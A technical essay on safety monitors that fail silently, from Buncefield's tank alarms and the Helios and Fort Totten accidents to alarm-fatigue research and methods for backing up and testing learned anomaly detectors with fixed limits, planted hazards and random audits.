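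A reviewer who asked only the first question would have approved the new switch. As the third row shows, the old switch's broken cord showed up in the test records, but the new switch's dropped lever did not.

TAV's published documents did not explain the difference between the contact arrangements, so the reviewer could not have filled in this table from them. But a technician with the new switch on a workbench could have put the lever in each position, lifted the weight and noted whether the contacts changed. That would have taken a few minutes and required no knowledge of how the magnet worked.

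The review should also cover small parts. At Buncefield, investigators found that a newer type of unit had replaced the ones connecting the high-level switches to the alarm panel. The change compromised the original protection against broken wires and short circuits, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed it.

### Testing after every intervention

Every repair, replacement or bypass should end with a test of the alarm in the condition the technician will leave it in. At Buncefield, the technician tested the switch with the lever up and then left it with the lever loose.

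The Health and Safety Executive's *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches* gives a better sequence. The technician raises the lever, confirms that the alarms or shutdown devices operate, returns the lever to its working position and locks it there. If the switch fails, the site must protect the tank by other means.

This sequence still relies on somebody setting the lever correctly after the test. When installing a new switch, technicians can check the lever's position by locking it before they lift the weight. If it is locked in the wrong position, the alarm will not sound. Once the weight is out of reach inside the tank, a second person should inspect the lock instead.

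After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. The pin is better than a checklist because it works even if the technician does not know why the lever matters.

### Acting on repeated faults

When the Buncefield gauge stuck, somebody usually got it working again, so each failure looked like a solved problem. Supervisors did not always log the failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. Motherwell had no system for spotting repeated faults in one instrument. The gauging system stored its readings, which investigators later used to help count the failures, and a simple program could have counted them every week.

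A workable rule would be to log every fault, including those that clear by themselves. A second fault of the same kind within 30 days is reported to the operations manager. A third is reported to someone with the authority to stop deliveries, who must either take the tank out of use until engineers find the cause or sign a permit that requires a substitute watch on the tank. If the gauge had stuck at regular intervals, the third failure would have come around September 22, about 11 weeks before the explosion.

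The person who receives the third report must have real authority, including the freedom to accept a financial penalty for slowing or stopping an operation. Supervisors at Buncefield could stop two of the three pipelines only indirectly, for example by phoning another terminal. They also understood that those pipelines had priority, because the company could face a financial penalty for slowing or stopping them.

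The same person should consider what the repeated fault means for the backup. One Buncefield supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. If Motherwell had installed, without a padlock, another switch of the same model, it could easily have failed in the same way. Someone who asked why the first switch was not enough, and then inspected it, might have found the loose lever.

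## Telling people that the monitor has failed, and what they do next

Detecting a failed alarm within minutes is useful only if somebody then understands what protection is gone and knows how to work without it. In 2003 FirstEnergy's computers paged only the IT staff. In two other accidents the signals reached the people in charge, but an airline crew misread theirs, and subway controllers got so many that they had little chance of spotting the ones that mattered.

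### How urgent a dead alarm is

People usually have more time to deal with a failed alarm than with the hazard itself, so the failure message should be less urgent than the hazard warning. Cockpit designers already sort alerts by urgency. The current US rule, reproduced in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011 and divides alerts into three categories.

| Category | When pilots need to know | When they need to act | Color |
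|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | At once | Red |
| Caution | At once | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | When they next scan the display | Later, if at all | Anything except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, usually through a light and a sound. If pilots suppress a faulty alert, the cockpit must show them clearly that it is suppressed.

The rule does not assign failed monitors to a category, but the FAA's guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), helps in choosing one. Pilots may not need an alert when one of several sensors fails, but they should get one when a system loses its only sensor. An alert can be more urgent in one phase of flight than in another. The FAA also asks manufacturers to assess the loss of an alert together with the condition it is meant to report. The old "non-essential" label for takeoff warnings did not account for that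 combination.

For the gasoline tank in the earlier examples, these principles might lead to the following categories.

| What has failed | Tank idle | Delivery under way |
|---|---|---|
| A second gauge, used only to check the first | Message to maintenance | Advisory |
| The main alarm or the backup alarm | Advisory | Caution |
| Both alarms | Caution | Warning: stop the delivery |

The alert category has to change when the delivery starts. If an operator read an advisory at noon while the tank was idle, it should come back as an amber light and a sound when someone opens the inlet valve at seven in the evening.

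### One horn with two meanings

On August 14, 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressurization in manual mode, so nothing was regulating the pressure automatically. Greece's accident investigation board, AAIASB (2006), thought an engineer might have left the selector there after checking the cabin for leaks overnight. The pilots missed the setting in three successive checks. The only sign was a green light labeled MANUAL, and AAIASB pointed out that green does not normally suggest anything unusual. An amber light would probably have caught the pilots' attention.

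About five minutes after takeoff, as the airplane climbed through 12,000 feet, a horn warned that the air in the cabin was getting thin. On the 737, the same horn sounded on the ground if the crew tried to take off with the wrong settings. The pilots briefly disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, as a pilot would in response to a takeoff warning. The captain then radioed the airline to report a takeoff warning, although the airplane was designed so that this warning could not sound in flight.

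AAIASB attributed the mistake to pilots' usual experience of the horn. Pilots set it off every time they test the takeoff warning with the throttles, but most will never hear it as a cabin pressure warning. The test is still worth doing, but on this airplane each one strengthened the association between the horn and takeoff.

A second shared signal, the amber "master caution" light, made matters worse. This light prompts pilots to look for a more specific light elsewhere. It came on at about 17,000 feet, around the time that the equipment cooling system showed a fault and the passengers' oxygen masks dropped. The pilots did not cancel it for 53 seconds, so it could not come on again for the second event, and nothing prompted them to look for another problem. The captain talked to the ground about cooling fans. An engineer asked him to confirm that the pressurization selector was on automatic,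 but the airplane kept climbing. Lack of oxygen then incapacitated the pilots, the airplane flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

The first remedy was a procedural change in 2006, when the FAA required crews to memorize some of the emergency steps. But EASA's *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009) reported that several more crews had since failed to recognize the horn until they looked at the cabin pressure instruments. One crew took it for a cell phone. The accident eventually led to changes in the cockpit itself, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-300* (2022). The incidents in between suggest that a new procedure does little to help crews recognize an ambiguous sound.

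The FAA now advises pairing any sound that has several meanings with a light, message or vibration that identifies the condition. A separate sound for monitor failure is even safer. If a failed sensor sets off the overfill horn, operators will rush to a tank that is not overfilling. After a few such trips, they may assume that the next horn also means a failed sensor.

### What the message should say, and to whom

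Human-factors guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) recommends that a written alert give the general system, the specific part and the nature of the problem, such as "FAIL", "HOT" or "LOW". "LEVEL ALARM, TANK 12, FAIL" would meet that standard. An operator who rarely sees the message also needs to know what it means, for example "Nothing will sound if Tank 12 overfills. Start a hand watch or stop the delivery." The technician needs different information, such as which server has stopped responding.

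Both people should get their messages at the same time, and the operator should have to acknowledge the alert. If nobody does so within a few minutes, the alert should go to the shift supervisor. The alert, like a heartbeat, needs a route outside the system it reports on.

The operator should be able to silence the sound, because a dead alarm may take hours to repair and a continuous tone would interfere with the substitute watch. For a stall warning, by contrast, the DOT guidance recommends a tone that pilots cannot cancel while the stall lasts. The amber light should stay on, though. The FAA lets pilots clear a written message while the fault persists only if they can recall it, and they need a way to know that cleared messages are waiting.

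The cockpit rule also says that an alert must disappear when its cause does. An alert about a failed monitor should therefore clear only when a test event has produced an alarm on the operator's screen. A restart is not enough, because at FirstEnergy a light linked to the server would have gone out while the alarms were still frozen.

### Eight thousand messages a week

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The crash killed the operator of the moving train and eight other people aboard it, and ambulances took 52 people to hospitals. The NTSB found that the automatic control system was no longer detecting the stopped train and kept sending speed commands to the train behind it.

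The system located trains by sending an electrical signal along each section of track. If the section was empty, the signal reached a receiver at the far end and energized a relay. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the relay lost power and the section showed as occupied. A cut cable would also make the section show as occupied, which makes this a fail-safe design. But at Fort Totten the equipment was generating a false signal that looked like the real one, so the section showed as empty with a train standing on it.

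Metro's control center had a program that could expose such faults by comparing neighboring sections. It raised a "failed vacant" alarm if, for example, a section read empty in the middle of a moving train, and a "failed occupied" alarm if a section read occupied with no train near it. The NTSB counted about 3,000 "failed vacant" and 5,000 "failed occupied" alarms each week, or one on average about every 76 seconds.

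Metro had classified both alarms as minor because faulty sections set them off so often. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. If a train disappeared from every section and did not reappear within 30 seconds, the program removed it from the screen without any alarm. This rule was meant to clear "ghost" trains, which the faulty sections created more than 1,000 times a week, but it would also have removed a real train that the system could no longer detect.

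Tyson (2010) reported in the Washington Post that an NTSB investigator had found control-center staff were not acknowledging the alarms. But the NTSB concluded that, with so many routine alarms, the controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming or to warn either operator.

The probable cause was the faulty track equipment and Metro's failure to adopt a better test across its network. Metro had developed the test after two near-collisions in 2005. Two crews had worked at the site within five days of the crash, and the test would have shown them that the section was not detecting trains.

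Still, the alarm list could have been far more useful. Repairing about 100 of the roughly 3,000 track sections would have removed more than half of the alarms. The list should also have separated sections that wrongly read occupied, which stops trains, from sections that wrongly read empty, which can hide a train from the one behind it. A program could also have picked out any section that had been quiet for months and then began to fail under every train.

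### How a backup changes the share of real alarms

A backup alarm also adds messages. The company in the earlier example has 500 tanks and 50 real events a year. Suppose each main alarm also gives 0.3 false alarms a year, or 150 across the company. The table shows the effect of adding a backup to every tank, using the earlier reliability figures with a β of 10%. If both alarms sound for the same event, they count as one.

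| Protection | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share that are real | Unwarned events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main alarm only | 49.6 | 150 | 25% | 0.44 |
| With a backup that gives as many false alarms | 50.0 | 300 | 14% | 0.05 |
| With a backup that gives a tenth as many | 50.0 | 165 | 23% | 0.05 |

In the second row, the backup warns of 0.39 events a year that would otherwise have come without warning, but it also adds 150 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real falls from one in four to one in seven.

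The backup's own credibility suffers much more. When both alarms work, a real event sets off both. The backup sounds alone either because it is giving a false alarm, which happens 150 times a year, or because the main alarm has failed and the tank is too full, which happens 0.39 times a year. An operator who hears only the backup will therefore find an overfull tank about once in 386 times. The backup is there for that one case, but every operator will learn from experience to ignore it when it sounds alone. FirstEnergy's operators reasoned in much the same way when callers reported lost lines and the alarms stayed quiet.

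A backup that gives a tenth as many false alarms improves the odds to about 1 in 40. This is another reason to keep its limit clear of normal operation and to spend money on a sensor that seldom gives false readings. The site can also treat a lone alarm as a sign of a fault, because when only one alarm sounds, at least one of the two is wrong. The operator should check the tank by some third means and then report the fault, so that the response is worthwhile even when the tank is fine.

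### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means responding when it sounds, and *reliance* means getting on with other work while it is quiet. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed hazards to reduce only reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with an automatic aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. Misses seemed to affect only reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent), but false alarms also affected compliance (responding when it sounds an alarm). People who stop believing an alarm may also stop assuming that all is well when it is silent.

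In the same year, Wickens and Dixon published *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, which pooled 35 results from 20 studies. They estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check for themselves.

Designers should be careful with the 70% figure, because it comes from experiments in which faults were fairly common. A tank alarm that checks the level once a minute and gives a false alarm every three years is right on more than 99.99% of its checks, but three-quarters of its alarms could be false. For a rare hazard, the share of alarms that are real better predicts how operators will come to see them, and nobody has established a threshold for that share.

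A field study of false alarms was more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analyzed 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

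The two findings are compatible if false alarms do less harm where people can judge the hazard for themselves. Air traffic controllers watch the aircraft on radar all day, whereas a depot operator with one screen and a stack of windows may have only the alarm to go on. Showing the current level, its recent trend and the state of the pumps beside each alarm would help the operator judge the hazard too. This would not have helped Metro's staff much, because the train had disappeared from their display.

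### Whether a backup makes people less watchful

Sagan's argument predicts that people will slacken when they expect something else to catch the problem. The supervisors at Buncefield seem to fit this prediction, since they relied on the alarms to signal when a tank was full.

The classic experiment is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Forty people took part in two versions of a simulated flight, each with four half-hour sessions. In the first version, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault without any sign, and the person was supposed to notice and correct it.

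The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either 88% or 56%, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. People with the constant system noticed about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the changing one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second version, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the failures very well whether or not the reliability varied.

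People in the experiment missed failures when they had other work and the system behaved predictably, as is the case in most control rooms. This does not show that automation always makes people careless. The result also fits a more charitable explanation than complacency, which is that a busy person has good reason to look less often at something that rarely needs attention.

Later studies reached different conclusions about how far this applies to real jobs. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially when the system moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found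 no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic power-plant simulator. Trained crews may keep track of a plant better than students keep track of a computer game. But a simulator session is a poor imitation of a quiet night shift, because the crew know that something is likely to happen.

Two studies looked at adding people instead of machines. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss an event that the automation had failed to report. Cymek (2018) found in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* that people checked the automation less when they thought a partner was also checking it. This is direct evidence, at least from a laboratory, that people shirk when they share a task. It is also a reason to make one named person responsible for watching in place of a failed monitor.

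None of these experiments put a second alarm behind the first, so they are only indirect evidence about backup alarms. An operator who already depends on the main alarm probably has little watchfulness left to lose, but one who still takes hourly readings could easily come to see them as pointless once a backup is installed. A site that adds a backup should therefore keep any manual readings it relies on. The 1993 result also suggests that occasional visible failures keep people alert. Unannounced tests, in which an alarm stays silent and someone has to notice, could provide such failures without waiting for real ones.

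### Running without the monitor

Once operators know that a monitor has failed, they can watch the hazard themselves, slow the work or stop it. They need to know beforehand which of these to do and for how long, because the person on shift will be under pressure to carry on.

Under Revision 6 of the industry's guidance, US nuclear plants classified an unplanned loss of control-room indications lasting 15 minutes or longer as an Unusual Event, the lowest of four emergency levels. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, recently deleted this rule in Revision 7. In its change summary (NEI, 2024), the institute argues that the loss alone poses little risk and that plants have the procedures and people to deal with it without activating an emergency plan.

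The loss now counts as an emergency, classed as an Alert, if it coincides with a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) or the start of emergency core cooling. An Alert calls in the plant's full emergency organization. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has endorsed Revision 7, but the 15-minute rule may remain in force at some plants because they adopt new schemes through license amendments. Susquehanna in Pennsylvania adopted Revision 6 this way, with NRC approval.

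The new rule follows the same logic as the tank table, in which a failed monitor becomes an emergency when people need it. The old rule had the advantage that its time limit applied whether or not anyone thought the loss was important. A nuclear plant can probably do without that limit because it has other procedures for lost indications, but a fuel depot without such procedures should keep it.

Revision 7 also turns an informal fallback into a rule. If the instruments that measure earthquakes are out of service, the plant declares an Unusual Event when control-room staff feel a possible earthquake and the shift manager confirms it by whatever means seem appropriate. This works because people can feel an earthquake without instruments. Anyone standing in for a tank monitor needs separate measurements, such as the hand measurements and phone calls in the earlier bypass permit, because people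 can't feel a tank filling.

Slowing the work gives a person time to do the monitor's job. In the earlier heartbeat example, people had five minutes to spare before the tank overflowed. Halving the flow doubles the 15-minute filling time and leaves them 20 minutes to spare. Similarly, on a railroad without reliable train detection, drivers can go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see.

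A rough calculation can set the time limit. The single alarm in the worked example, tested yearly, is dead without anyone knowing for an average of 77 hours a year. If the tank is filling a tenth of the time, about 7.7 of those hours fall during deliveries. A site that wants known outages to add no more than a tenth to the risk from these unnoticed failures can allow about 46 minutes of filling a year with no alarm and no watch. With a watch that catches nine out of ten overfills, it can allow 7.7 hours of filling. These limits apply to each tank and assume it has no working backup.

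A procedure for losing the alarm during a delivery might then look like this:

| Time since the monitor-failure alert | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| At once | Measures the level by hand, compares it with the volume pumped, and asks for half the flow |
| 10 minutes | Stops the delivery unless a named person has taken over the watch |
| 7 hours | Stops the delivery, which restarts only after a repair and a test, or under a manager's permit |

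The first step comes before any repair, because the tank may already have passed its alarm level while the alarm was not working. The operator also needs authority to take the last step without phoning for permission.

Stopping is not always safe or possible. Shutting down a chemical reactor can be riskier than running it for another hour under close watch, and an airplane cannot stop in flight. Its crew can use other instruments, avoid the conditions the failed monitor was meant to warn about, or land early.

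## Backing up a learned anomaly detector

Operators can switch to manual monitoring only if they know that the automated monitor has failed. They may not find out when a learned anomaly detector fails, because it can stop recognizing a hazard while all its hardware and software keep running. It still sends its heartbeat signal, and it may raise enough alarms about other things that nobody notices the missing ones.

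### From normal records to an alarm

Engineers usually have plenty of records of a machine running normally and very few of it failing, so they fit the detector to the normal records. The detector scores each new reading by how far it departs from those records and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose a pump bearing runs at 60 °C on average, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 2 °C. The simplest score is the distance from the average in standard deviations, so 63 °C scores 1.5 and 68 °C scores 4. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds below 54 °C or above 66 °C. Real detectors combine many measurements. Some predict the next reading and use the size of the prediction error as the score. An *isolation forest* repeatedly splits the data at random places and gives high scores to readings that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

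Engineers often choose the threshold by the number of false alarms they can tolerate. If 1 in 1,000 normal readings exceeds it, a detector that scores one reading a minute will give about ten false alarms a week. That figure doesn't measure missed hazards, because the normal records contain no hazards, so a detector could meet its false-alarm target and still miss every hazard.

### Going silent while still running

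*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers on monitoring such systems. It distinguishes *data drift*, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from *concept drift*, in which the same inputs come to mean something different.

Drift often causes false alarms, which people notice. But when it moves normal readings away from the alarm threshold, the detector can miss faults without anyone noticing. If a new cooler lowers the bearing's usual temperature from 60 °C to 56 °C, a fault that adds 7 °C raises it to only 63 °C, which the detector still counts as normal. Before the change, the same fault would have raised it to 67 °C and set off the alarm. Concept drift would occur if technicians switched to a lubricant that breaks down at 64 °C. The readings would look the same, but some that used to be safe would now be dangerous.

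A broken input can be even harder to notice. Many programs cannot compute a score when a value is missing, so they substitute a default, often the average. If the temperature sensor fails and the program substitutes the average, 60 °C, the score is zero, which is the most normal score possible.

Retraining is the usual way to handle drift, but it can make the detector treat a fault as normal. Suppose the detector compares each day's average temperature, which barely varies, with the average of the previous 30 days, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 6 °C. A failing bearing warms by 0.3 °C a day. The 30-day average lags by 15.5 days, so the difference settles at 4.65 °C and the alarm never sounds, even after 100 days, when the bearing is 30 °C too hot. A detector that kept its original average would have raised the alarm in three weeks.

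Some faults never show in the data. A crack in the pump's shaft may leave the bearing temperature unchanged until the shaft breaks, so no temperature threshold will reveal the crack.

### Why a constant failure rate does not fit

The earlier formulas assumed that each alarm develops hidden failures at a constant rate and is as good as new if it passes a proof test. Those assumptions suit a float switch, which mostly either works or does not. A learned detector may catch every overheated bearing but miss every cracked shaft on the same day, so it needs a separate detection rate for each kind of hazard.

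A learned detector also tends to lose abilities when something changes, such as the season, a supplier or a software version, rather than at random. A company with 500 float switches can expect them to seize at different times, but if it retrains 500 copies of one detector on the same night, they may all lose the ability to detect the same fault by morning.

A yearly test makes little sense for a program that can change at any time. A site should test the detector after every retraining, software update or change of sensor, and also at regular intervals because outside conditions can drift without notice. The site should record what share of each type of hazard the detector caught, when this was last measured, and what has changed since.

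### Gradual faults in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested whether detectors would flag a gradual fault in a robot's sensors. Hong used four simulated robots that had learned to move by trial and error. For each one, a separate model predicted the next set of sensor readings, and the prediction error was the warning signal. One kind of detector tracked the recent average of the error, another tracked its variability, and a third checked whether individual errors were unusually large.

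After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew steadily for the rest of a 1,000-step run. Hong tested 16 growth rates, with 80 runs for each condition. As the rate rose, the detector went abruptly from almost never catching the error to almost always catching it. The rate at which this happened depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For one robot, the error had to grow about 13 times as fast to be caught at the strictest setting as at the most sensitive one. A larger and more accurate prediction model made practically no difference.

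Hong then tried an error that rose and fell every 100 steps. No detector flagged it on any robot, even at the greatest strength. Hong calls this a fundamental limit, arguing that the positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle.

The data do not support quite so strong a claim. At the same nominal strength, the steady error could grow to 700 times the peak of the oscillating one, so the two tests were far from equal. The strongest oscillation peaked at 0.5. On the robot mentioned above, barely detectable steady errors would have reached between 0.2 and 2.8 by the end of a full run, depending on the settings. Some oscillations were therefore as large as steady errors that the more sensitive settings detected, but a much larger oscillation might have been detected too. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation either, since the third kind of detector did not average anything. The experiment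 does establish that three quite different detectors had the same blind spot when they all read the same error signal.

The detectors were too slow for the one-legged robot, Hopper. At one intermediate strength of steady error, it fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector had raised an alarm. The detectors needed about 50 steps of faulty data. Hopper was already unstable and fell in about half of its runs with almost no fault, but the stronger fault clearly made it fall sooner. Hong concludes that fragile systems need monitoring from outside. The outside monitor would also have to be faster, because one that took 50 steps would still raise its alarm too late.

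### Fixed limits against a learned forest

Particle physicists have to know whether the thousands of channels in their instruments are working properly. *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) describes software that monitors these channels in several independent ways, including fixed rules written by experts and an isolation forest. To compare the rules with the forest, Benslama added eight kinds of fault to records from a simulated instrument. Of the 2,800 test records, 2,720 had a fault and 80 were clean.

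The fixed rules caught 33.2% of the faults and the forest caught 53.9%. The totals hide large differences between faults.

| Planted fault | Records | Fixed rules caught | Forest caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead or nearly dead channel | 160 | 54% | 100% |
| Steady random noise | 400 | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 320 | 59% | 88% |
| Change in amplification | 640 | **62%** | 45% |
| Clipped pulses | 240 | 0% | 56% |
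| False echoes after each pulse | 320 | 0% | 30% |
| Less light reaching the sensor | 320 | 0% | 22% |
| Pulses arriving at the wrong time | 320 | 0% | 21% |

The rules scored zero on these four faults because they checked the share of good pulses, the background noise and the calibration, none of which the faults change. Adjusting the limits would not help, but an engineer who thought of clipped pulses could add a rule for them in a few lines. The rules did better than the forest on changes in amplification because they checked the calibration directly, whereas the forest had to detect the change among many measurements.

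Benslama does not report what share of the faults was caught by at least one of the two detectors, the forest or the rules. Based on the table's percentages, it was between about 58% and 69%, so the rules add between 4 and 15 percentage points as a backup to the forest. These percentages depend on the mix of faults, which included some that were deliberately too faint to detect.

Neither monitor gave a false alarm on the 80 clean records, but 80 records are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A false-alarm rate of up to 3.7% would still be consistent with this result. At that rate, a forest could raise about 32 false alarms on the 871 channel records that the rules did not flag in a separate run of the simulated instrument.

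Two features of the software address the silent failures described above. When a measurement is missing, the forest receives an extra input marking it as missing, so a dead sensor can make a channel look more anomalous rather than more normal. Another monitor follows the trend of each measurement and warns if one is heading for a limit. In the demonstration, this monitor flagged a channel whose amplification was drifting too slowly to cross any fixed limit before the run ended.

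Benslama also keeps the monitors' results separate and gives staff a list of the channels where they differ. Averaging the results would have hidden these differences.

### A monitor that learned from 20 normal runs

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied programs that AI coding agents had written to do a job unattended, such as playing an arcade game or adding servers to a busy service. They changed the programs' surroundings; in one submarine game, for instance, the divers the player was supposed to rescue began to swim away. They counted a program as failing if it lost more than half its normal performance.

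The agents had written checks into the programs to detect such changes, but the checks missed half or more of the failures in four of the five kinds of task. The researchers compared these checks with a *general monitor*, which used 20 normal runs of each program to learn the usual ranges of simple statistics, such as how often each kind of object moved or vanished. They also tried a one-line *outcome rule* that raised an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescued divers, fell below half the normal average.

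The results below are for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The last column covers programs that kept working despite the change, so any alarm about them was unnecessary.

| Task | Failures | General monitor missed | Outcome rule missed | General monitor's unnecessary alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine game | 168 | 5% | 7% | 69% |
| Second arcade game | 22 | 18% | 9% | 58% |
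| Adding servers | 25 | 0% | 8% | 52% |
| Daily report from several apps | 28 | 61% | Not available | 40% |
| Survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 100% |

On the first three tasks, the general monitor missed few failures and seldom raised an alarm when nothing had changed, but it reacted to harmless changes nearly as readily as to harmful ones. In the survival game it missed no failures, but this isn't useful because it also raised an alarm on 68% of days with no change. The outcome rule did about as well on the first three tasks, with far fewer unnecessary alarms, because it measured what people cared about.

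The daily report was harder because the program could not observe whether its report was right. The general monitor missed 61% of the failures because the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record. Codex did much better when the researchers told it that its own checks were the only thing that would call it back for repairs. It then wrote checks that made separate requests for the same information and compared the answers, and these checks missed none of 122 failures.

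The general monitor's figure for the submarine game somewhat overstates its performance, because Cao and colleagues developed the monitor on that game and earlier versions missed 42% and 20% of the failures. They did freeze its rules before the changes reported here.

### Choosing a backup

The three studies raise the same design question: what information does the backup have that the detector lacks? The table lists four candidates for the pump.

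| Backup | What it does not depend on | What it may still share or miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit, such as a thermal switch that trips at 80 °C | Training data, retraining and the detector's software | A sensor, unless it has its own; any fault that stays below the limit |
| A detector on different data, such as the pump's sound | The temperature sensor and everything that processes its readings | The same engineers' idea of normal; a change that affects both kinds of data |
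| Delayed ground truth, such as what mechanics find when they open the pump | The detector's inputs and score | Arrives late; mechanics may open only the pumps that raised an alarm |
| A random human audit of pumps that raised no alarm | The detector's view of which pumps deserve attention | Faults that the inspector cannot recognize; takes time |

The thermal switch should come first where people can state a physical limit for the hazard in advance. In the retraining example, it would have stopped the bearing after 67 days, later than a good detector would have but before the bearing reached 81 °C. The switch and the sound detector can warn in time to prevent harm. The other two backups mainly reveal that the learned detector has been missing problems, so they protect later pumps.

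According to Naveed and colleagues, the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for drift instead. A drift alarm is a useful prompt to test the detector, but it can't show whether the detector is missing hazards. The general monitor's unnecessary alarms suggest that staff who treat every drift alarm as an emergency will soon start ignoring them.

A second model trained on the same data is easy to add as a backup, but it can miss the same problems as the first. Both receive the same default values when a sensor fails, and if the training records contain an unnoticed fault, both will treat it as normal. Hong's detectors shared a blind spot although they worked in different ways, just as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same hard cases.

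A second model can still help. Cao and colleagues ran a standard learned anomaly detector on the same statistics as their general monitor. On a larger set of 295 failures in the submarine game, the detector missed 52% and the general monitor missed 3%. A better method can therefore find warnings in the data that the first method overlooked, but it cannot recover what the sensors never measured.

### Planting known hazards

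A *known-positive test* feeds the detector made-up or recorded hazards and counts how many raise the alarm. If the cases are independent and the detector's true detection rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 95% and *n* at 59, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. A detector with a lower rate would pass even less often, so if the detector catches all 59, the tester can rule out a rate below 95% with 95% confidence.

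The same reasoning gives the number of cases for other targets.

| Detection rate to rule out | Planted cases needed, with no misses | Planted cases needed, with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester should decide the number of cases and how many misses to allow before testing starts, because adding cases after each miss until the figures look good invalidates the test.

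The result applies only to hazards like those planted. Benslama's forest caught all 160 dead channels, which would rule out a detection rate below 98% for that fault, but it caught only 21% of the pulses that arrived at the wrong time. An engineer who had planted only dead channels would have trusted the detector without discovering this weakness.

A site that needs a 95% detection rate for each of eight kinds of fault has to plant 59 cases of each kind, or 472 altogether. If it spreads 59 cases across all eight, each kind gets about seven, and detecting seven out of seven rules out only rates below 65%. The cases within each kind must also differ, because 59 copies of one recording amount to a single test.

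Testers should introduce the planted hazard as close to the sensor as possible. If a tester types 75 °C into the scoring program, the alarm may sound even though the real sensor is dead and the program is replacing its missing readings with 60 °C. Warming the sensor would expose the failure. Benslama altered the raw signals and ran them through the same processing as real ones. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody can safely create the hazard.

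Between full tests, a site can plant one case a day to catch a sudden drop in the detection rate. If the rate falls to 50%, the first miss will come after two days on average. If it falls from 99% to 90%, the first miss will take ten days on average, and a single miss is weak evidence of a decline. Staff have to keep the planted cases out of the records used for retraining, or the detector will gradually learn to treat the test hazards as normal.

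### Auditing items that raised no alarm

People can only plant hazards they have already thought of. To find others, they have to examine a random sample of the real items that the detector passed.

Suppose a bank's detector scores 100,000 card payments a month. It flags 1,000 of them, and 150 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Investigators then examine 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find two frauds. At that rate, the unflagged payments would include about 198 frauds, so the detector seems to catch 150 out of 348, or 43%.

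The audit shows that the detector misses some fraud, but two finds give only a very rough estimate of how much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to about 710 missed frauds, so the detector may be catching anywhere from 17% to 86% of fraud.

An audit that finds nothing can also be misleading. If investigators find no fraud in 1,000 payments, there could still be almost 300 frauds in the whole month. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 90% of fraud, they would have to rule out 17 or more misses. That would require examining about 16,000 payments, nearly a sixth of the total, and finding no fraud.

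As a rule of thumb, if one unflagged item in *r* is a hazard, an audit needs to check about 3*r* items for a 95% chance of finding at least one hazard. If one item in 10,000 is a hazard, that means checking about 30,000 items, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Random audits are therefore practical for card fraud or disease, but not for an event that a plant expects once in ten years. For such rare events, the plant has to rely on planted hazards and fixed limits.

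Investigators can examine fewer payments by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. They might examine one in ten of the payments that scored just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each fraud found in the first group then counts as ten when estimating the total missed, and each in the second counts as 1,000. The audit must include the second group, however small the fraction sampled, because a detector that has stopped detecting a type of fraud will give it an ordinary score.

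The investigators doing the audit also make mistakes. If they recognize only 80% of frauds, the true number of misses is a quarter higher than their estimate. If they wrongly call 1 in 200 honest payments fraudulent, they will report five false misses for every 1,000 payments, outnumbering the two real ones. A second person should check every apparent miss. Mixing in some flagged payments, without saying which they are, also helps keep the investigators from assuming at the start that every payment is harmless.

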